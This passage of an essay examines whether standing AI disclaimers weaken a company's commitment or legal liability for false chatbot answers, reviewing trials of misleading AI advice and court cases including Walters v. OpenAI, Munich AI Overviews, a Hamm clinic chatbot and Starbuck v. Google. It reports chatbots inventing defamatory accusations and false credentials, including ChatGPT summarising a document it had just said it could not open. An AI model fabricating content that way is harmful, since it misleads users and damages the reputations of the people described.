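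Medical training does not seem to stop people from being misled by AI errors. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading AI explanations made diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. But the course presumably taught them that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it did not fully protect them.

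### Seeing the same notice every day

People may stop noticing a warning that never changes. Bo and colleagues compare this to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. They expect a fixed disclaimer to work best for new or occasional chatbot users, but did not test this.

None of the experiments on notices lasted long enough to test whether repetition weakens their effect. Bo and colleagues showed people their disclaimer four times, and Nahar and colleagues showed theirs 18 times. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day gets 3,650 answers a year with the notice on screen. If repetition weakens a notice, the small benefits in these experiments would be even smaller for regular users.

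In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) claims to have found signs that people overlook AI disclaimers and that some take them as a mark of honesty, but the evidence is weak. In the survey, 52 people rated short passages about finance, medicine and AI that had either no disclaimer or one in small print, in bold or at the top. Where the disclaimer appeared made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them.

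The ratings are hard to interpret. People rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and the highest rating, for bold text, was only 3.40. Part of the evidence that people overlooked the AI disclaimer is a rating of 3.11 when it was at the top of the passage, which is far too close to 3.12 to support any conclusion. The idea that disclaimers make AI seem honest comes from participants' written comments, not from a measured rise in trust.

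Earlier exposure also complicates the better experiments. People in a group that saw no notice may still have remembered notices they had seen before. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 81 per cent said they had received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days. An experiment with such people can measure the effect of one more reminder, but not what would happen if nobody had ever told them that chatbots make mistakes.

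### From readers' behavior to the speaker's commitment

None of these experiments tested whether a general notice makes people blame the chatbot or its company less for a false answer. Todkar asked participants an open question about responsibility for harm but does not report their answers.

The nearest evidence concerns trust. After people had rated a chatbot, Warren and colleagues told them whether its answer was right. On a five-point scale, average trust fell by 1.42 points when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. On average, trust fell further after answers labelled high-confidence than after those labelled low-confidence. The researchers suggest that people may judge a confident error harshly because the label raised their expectations.

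Some of the eight interviewees had similar reactions to imagined cases. One said of a wrong answer with a low-confidence label, "at least I understood that it was low confidence". Another said they would be "very mad" about a wrong answer with a high-confidence label. This fits the view that hedging an answer reduces the speaker's responsibility for it. But each label applied to a single answer, so these reactions don't show that people would be as forgiving if a notice covered every answer.

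People can also lose trust in a source without blaming it, as they do with a thermometer that gives a wrong reading. So although the fall in trust looks like Peirce's penalty for a false assertion, it may not involve blame. The larger fall after high-confidence answers may be partly because people trusted those answers more to begin with.

Reliance is an even less direct guide to what people think the speaker owes, because the same behavior is compatible with different views. If the traveller ignores the notice and runs for the 10.15, they may think the company stands behind the answer, or they may think that nobody does but that the answer is probably right and there is no time to check. A traveller who heeds the notice and looks at the timetable may still expect a correction if the chatbot was wrong.

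Readers' behavior could matter more if commitment depends partly on what speakers and hearers both understand, as it does for Carson's negotiators. If users generally took the notice to mean that every answer was a guess, a company could argue that its chatbot's answers, like the negotiators' statements, carried no guarantee. We would then expect people who saw the notice to rely less on all answers, right or wrong. Nahar and colleagues found no such fall in the ratings of true answers, and Spearing and colleagues found that ChatGPT's notice had no significant effect on trust in AI-generated information. These results don't support the company's argument, but they don't refute it either, because people would behave the same way if they had stopped noticing the notice or already treated the answers as guesses.

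Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same wrong medicine dose with no notice, with a standing notice, or with "I think" in front of it, and then revealing the mistake. They could ask separately whether the speaker should explain the answer, withdraw it, apologise, or pay any resulting costs. If people demanded a correction just as often with the notice as without it but asked for less money, that would fit the view that a notice affects how much people rely on an answer and what amends they are due for a mistake, but leaves the speaker committed to the answer. The results would be evidence only of what people think a speaker owes them, and people could be too lenient or too harsh with a company that has warned them.

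## What have courts decided about the notice and the single false answer?

Courts in the United States and Germany ruled on false AI answers in at least four cases in 2025 and 2026. None of these courts held that a standing notice alone stops a false answer from counting as a statement of fact. One American court gave weight to a company's warnings, but the reader in that case had much stronger reasons to distrust the answer. Two German courts rejected the argument that people know AI makes mistakes, but neither had to consider a notice on the screen. Another American court has postponed the question until it has evidence.

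Three of the four cases concern damage to reputation. In American law the claim is for defamation, which roughly requires a false statement of fact that reaches a third person and harms the reputation of the person it is about. The user has seen the notice, but the person suing is the subject of the answer, who never agreed to the terms of use and may never have opened the chatbot. The company therefore has to argue that the notice changed how the user understood the answer, or that it showed the company was taking care.

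### A journalist with reasons to doubt

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the website AmmoLand, was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington state. The think tank AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts what happened. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. After Riehl tried the link twice more, ChatGPT produced a summary anyway, which said that the complaint accused a radio host called Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money.

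Nobody had accused Walters of any such thing. When Riehl asked for news reports on the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit began. Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), explains that Riehl already had a press release about the lawsuit and his own copy of the complaint. Within an hour and a half he knew the story was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

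OpenAI argued that no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact, and pointed to "the prominent warnings and disclaimers laced throughout the ChatGPT site", as quoted by AEI. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, it also suggested that its outputs can never really be factual assertions because they are "probabilistic". That second argument would make the notice unnecessary, but a statement produced using probabilities can still be a factual claim. If a railway used probabilities to predict when a late train will arrive, the time on its departure board would still be a claim about the train.

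In January 2024, Gwinnett County Superior Court denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss the case. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

Her first ground addresses the effect of a notice on a single answer more directly than anything in the other cases. In Georgia, a statement can be defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the person. Cason asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the summary. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes her answer at length. Riehl had seen OpenAI's repeated disclaimers, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses". He had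 also received replies from ChatGPT that it could not open the link and had no information about the period in question. Cason concluded that a reader who knew all this would not have believed that the output stated "actual facts" without trying to verify it.

It is hard to tell how much the disclaimers contributed. Suppose a passenger asks a station clerk about trains to York. The clerk says that the timetable is locked in another room and that the last one they saw was two years old, then answers "10.15". A sensible passenger will not treat the matter as settled, whether or not a sign over the desk warns of mistakes. Most people who read a chatbot's answer are in a quite different position, like a passenger who sees only the sign and hears a plain "10.15". Cason did not have to decide such a case.

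The lawyer Nataly Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, similarly points out that the court gave significant weight to Riehl's familiarity with ChatGPT but did not set a general test for a "reasonable AI user". She expects people to increasingly treat AI answers as authoritative as the systems improve, despite any disclaimers. If so, the same notice could protect a company less over time, even though it had become, if anything, too pessimistic about the answers.

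Tedone also considers how a court in England and Wales would treat similar facts. The Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader recognised the statement as false. OpenAI might therefore have won there too, even if the court gave its warnings no weight.

### Knowing that some answers are false

Cason's second ground was fault, and here OpenAI's warnings had an unusual role, because both sides relied on them.

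Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would produce falsehoods. Cason replied that he had found no case in which a publisher was negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Such a rule would make a company liable for every error, however careful it had been. It would also make an honest preface an admission of negligence, since Makinson's author also knows that the book contains mistakes. Cason counted the warnings as evidence of care, along with unrebutted expert testimony about OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors.

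Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on the subject of gun rights. American law requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) uses the warnings to argue that OpenAI did know. It compares the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…", and argues that libel law would be very different if "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" were enough to avoid liability.

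Cason's answer depends on the same distinction as the preface paradox. A company can be almost certain that some of its answers are false and still have good reason to think that each one is true. As AEI explains, Walters needed evidence that somebody at OpenAI could have known that the output Riehl received was probably false. He had none, and it was not enough that OpenAI knew ChatGPT made mistakes.

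This reasoning is weaker for the kinds of questions the chatbot usually gets wrong. For example, a summary of a document that ChatGPT could not open was very likely to be false. Still, the legal test concerns what particular people knew, and there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known what ChatGPT was telling Riehl.

If a general admission is poor evidence that the company knew a particular answer was false, it also gives readers little reason to conclude that the answer is false. The first two grounds are therefore most consistent with each other if the first rests mainly on the specific red flags rather than the notice.

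The third ground was that Walters had suffered no harm, as he admitted under questioning. He also could not recover punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI to correct or retract the output, which Georgia law requires first. The court did not rely on the warnings for either conclusion.

AEI welcomes the ruling because it gives companies an incentive to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists an incentive to check a chatbot's answers. Goldman is more cautious about drawing lessons from such a weak claim. He notes that if the disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is no point in bringing such lawsuits. He also worries about the court's use of industry standards, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets those standards itself.

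### Would a warning protect a newspaper?

The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that an AI company can be liable for libel, or written defamation, even if it admits that its AI may make errors. Google's chatbot was still called Bard at the time, and its notice warned of "inaccurate or offensive information that doesn't represent Google's views".

Volokh first argues that users who agree to a disclaimer by contract may give up some of their own rights, but not those of other people whom the chatbot might defame.

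Volokh then imagines a newspaper reporting that its research has revealed a named man to be a child molester. The newspaper could not escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate, and a front-page warning that it sometimes publishes inaccurate information would be even less likely to protect it. He therefore regards a standing notice as weaker protection than a hedge attached to the specific report.

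His other examples show that even a hedge may not prevent liability. Someone who writes "I may be misremembering" before saying that a named woman has a conviction for embezzlement can still be liable, as can someone who repeats an accusation and calls it a rumour. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, people who repeat a libel can be liable even if they say they don't believe it. In the pharmacy example, "I think" reduced what the pharmacist owed the parent. A hedge helps the speaker less in defamation law because that law protects the person spoken about, whose reputation can suffer from a rumour even if nobody has vouched for it.

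The law does make exceptions. Some courts protect even-handed reporting of serious charges that a prominent organisation has made against a public figure. The law also sometimes allows people to pass on a rumour to a friend who needs to know it, such as a rumour that the friend's employee is a thief. Volokh argues that these exceptions would be pointless if admitting uncertainty were already a defence.

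Volokh accepts that a different kind of notice, one labeling a text as fiction or parody, may prevent liability because the text then makes no factual claim. The "entertainment purposes" clause in Microsoft's old terms partly resembled such a label. But he points out that AI companies don't describe their chatbots as producing fiction, which would be bad for business. They advertise them as generally reliable and acknowledge a risk of error.

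*Walters* partly answers Volokh, whose examples concern what the speaker has admitted, because Cason began with what the reader could reasonably believe. Readers who hear a rumour often suspect that it is partly true, whereas Riehl had reason to think that ChatGPT had never seen the document it was summarising. A newspaper would be in a similar position only if its reporter described a court file after telling readers that he could not open it and had heard no news for nearly two years.

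Understood this way, the two positions are compatible. Volokh denies that a general admission prevents liability by itself, and Cason had much more than a general admission to consider. The positions conflict only if a later court treats the disclaimers in *Walters* as sufficient. Volokh's newspaper example would then be a strong argument against that court, because it would be strange if a publisher could print any accusation it liked by keeping the same warning on every front page.

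### Google's own statement

The Munich ruling against Google, LG München I (2026), dates from 28 May 2026. That January, someone had searched for the name of a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and followed this with claims that the company was known for dubious business practices, along with descriptions of subscription traps and frequent name changes. Much of this seems to have come from material about other companies. The first source Google listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

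Google argued that it had only displayed information from other people's websites. The court disagreed for two main reasons. The overview answered the question in its own words and structure, including advice on what to do. It also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the supposed connection with the other companies. The court attributed the statements to Google because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

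The court gave three replies to Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. First, readers' ability to check a statement does not normally remove liability for it. German courts apply this rule to newspaper headlines, judging a headline that makes a complete claim by itself because many people read only the front page. Second, the overview was complete and understandable in itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check it. Third, the feature would be much less useful if everybody treated it as unreliable and had to read all the links anyway.

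A visible notice would count directly against the second reply, which depends on the overview giving no sign of unreliability. The judgment mentions the label "Overview with AI" and a box of further explanations that opened when a user clicked on three dots, but no warning about mistakes within the overview. The first and third replies would still hold, because "please check" only reminds readers of something they could already do, and displaying that reminder visibly doesn't make the feature more useful.

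The court also explains that a statement means what a sensible and unprejudiced public would understand by it, given any surrounding circumstances that readers could see. A notice next to the answer would be one of those circumstances. A German court could therefore give some weight to a prominent notice without departing from this ruling, but it would have to explain why the first and third replies did not still decide the case.

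The court also treated some of the statements as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. But it held that Google could claim only limited protection for them, because an algorithm had produced them and they did not express any person's conviction. Google was therefore responsible for opinions that nobody held, which is close to the idea of a proxy assertion.

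The court added that if Google were responsible only for obviously unlawful statements, the publishers would have had nobody to sue over the rest, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims. Löhr's responsibility gap was therefore a practical problem for the court, which avoided it by holding Google responsible.

### The clinic's chatbot

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm heard a similar argument on 12 May 2026, in the case of the chatbot that gave two German doctors qualifications they did not have. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment. The defendant was the doctors' company, which offers cosmetic treatments. In April 2025 the chatbot on its website answered "Yes" when asked whether "Rick and Nick" were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and then offered an appointment. Asked two further questions, it gave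 the doctors specialist titles that do not exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training.

The company said that the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from its own texts, which contained no such claim. The court treated the chatbot as a technical tool through which the company communicated with patients. After a consumer association complained, the company had quickly added an instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The court took this as proof that the company had enough control over the answers.

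The company also argued that the false answers could not have influenced anyone's decisions, because consumers know that chatbots make mistakes and know to check the facts. The court replied that there is no such general rule of experience. It thought that many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they see machines as less prone to error than humans. It added that the company would surely not have put a chatbot on its website if potential customers distrusted AI answers.

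The judges cited no study for their claim about trust, though experiments in which people readily followed wrong AI advice give it some support. The judgment does not mention an on-screen notice. The company relied on supposedly common knowledge, so the ruling leaves open whether an actual notice would have helped.

The Hamm ruling does not directly contradict *Walters*. Cason had evidence about what one experienced user, Riehl, knew and had seen, while the Hamm court had to consider the average consumer. But it makes it harder for a company to assume that its users think like Riehl.

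### Who saw which warning?

The most recent of the four cases raises the question of the notice most directly, but the court has not decided it. Robert Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made about him between August and October 2025. They included false claims that he had committed sexual assault, had a criminal record and had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that the statements are true, but it asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Adams (2026) denied that request in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026.

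At this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win. Google argued that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable person could have relied on the statements. Adams replied that the complaint described no warnings and that neither side had attached them as an exhibit. Google asked the court to accept their contents without proof, but Adams declined because nobody had established which warnings, if any, had been shown to the people who read about Starbuck. Their wording and prominence were also unknown.

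Google relied on *Walters*, which it read as applying two tests: whether a reasonable reader could have believed the statement, and whether the actual reader did. Adams noted that Delaware law does not require the second, so a company there could not win merely by showing that a particular user did not believe the false statement. Cason had applied the first test only after the parties had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew.

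Google also argued that its warnings showed it had not acted with actual malice. But Starbuck alleges that his lawyers wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Prior notice of this kind was missing from *Walters*. If the letters identified the same false claims, and the right people at Google read them and did nothing, Google may have known that particular statements were false. A general warning that answers may be wrong would then be a poor defence for repeating them.

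Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately engineered its AI to defame him. His evidence includes an "admission" by the AI. Adams assumed for now that this might be true, and noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood.

Starbuck also claimed that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not accuse the AI of constantly making things up and then rely on it for the number. Adams replied that to ignore the number, the court would have to infer that the AI's statements were never true. That is logically right, since a source that is often wrong may still be correct on a particular occasion. But it shows only that the figure could be true, and Starbuck will need better evidence that other people received the false statements about him. Adams acknowledged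 that this might be difficult.

### What could still change

None of these decisions comes from a country's highest court, and at least three of the disputes may not be over.

| Case | Evidence of warnings before the court | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* (Georgia) | Yes, with evidence that the reader had seen them | OpenAI won | Decided without a trial; Tedone mentions no appeal in her review of July 2026 |
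| Clinic chatbot (Hamm) | None mentioned | The clinic's company lost | The court allowed a further appeal on points of law |
| AI Overviews (Munich) | Explanations behind a menu | Google lost on most points | Interim injunction, not yet final in June 2026 |
| *Starbuck* (Delaware) | Google referred to warnings but did not supply them | Google's motion to dismiss failed | The case can proceed to the gathering of evidence |

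*Starbuck* is the most likely of the four to produce a ruling on the notice, because Google has said it will rely on its warnings. The case survived a motion to dismiss, but Starbuck could still lose. *Walters* also survived one, and OpenAI won sixteen months later. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so it could still argue later that nobody should treat a chatbot's answer as a statement of fact.

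### Liability is not the same as commitment

These courts decided who was liable, and sometimes how a reader would understand an answer. They did not decide whether anyone had made an assertoric commitment. A party can be liable without having made such a commitment, or can have made one without being liable.

Two of Cason's three grounds, fault and damages, would have defeated Walters's claim even if ChatGPT's summary had fully counted as an assertion. A speaker can be fully committed to a false claim and still owe no damages. Suppose the station clerk tells a colleague that a certain passenger has stolen a bicycle. The colleague knows that this is false and doesn't repeat it, so the passenger suffers no harm. The passenger's claim for damages might fail, as Walters's did, but the clerk still made an accusation and ought to take it back.

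Conversely, a company can be liable without having asserted anything. The Munich court applied a rule under which someone who causes an unlawful interference must stop it, whether or not they were at fault. The court called the overview Google's own statement, which supports the view that companies speak through their AI, but it did so to decide who had to prevent the harm. A philosopher who thinks that nobody asserts a chatbot's answers could therefore still accept the injunction.

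Cason's first ground is harder to separate from commitment. If a reasonable reader would not take a text as stating facts, perhaps its producer has not vouched for it, as with Carson's negotiators. Riehl's own disbelief doesn't establish this, because people often disbelieve things that others have plainly asserted. A reasonable reader's view is better evidence, because it concerns the setting and not just one person's reaction. But that setting included the chatbot's earlier reply that it could not read the document. The ruling therefore gives some support to the idea that a setting can remove the guarantee behind an answer, but much less to the idea that a notice alone can.

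The German cases also show that the law can require more than a retraction, whereas in ordinary conversation a speaker who corrects a mistake and apologises has usually done enough. Google's overviews had changed by the time of the judgment, and the new ones warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The clinic's company had admitted the error and fixed its chatbot. Google and the clinic's company still lost, partly because neither had made a binding promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the false claims.

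None of the four courts had to decide what a company owes a user who loses money by relying on a false answer. Walters, Starbuck and the publishers complained about what an AI had said about them, and a consumer association brought the case against the clinic's company. A traveller who sued after missing a train because of a chatbot's false answer would, unlike Walters, have seen the notice and accepted the terms of use, including any request to check the answer and any limit on what the company would pay.
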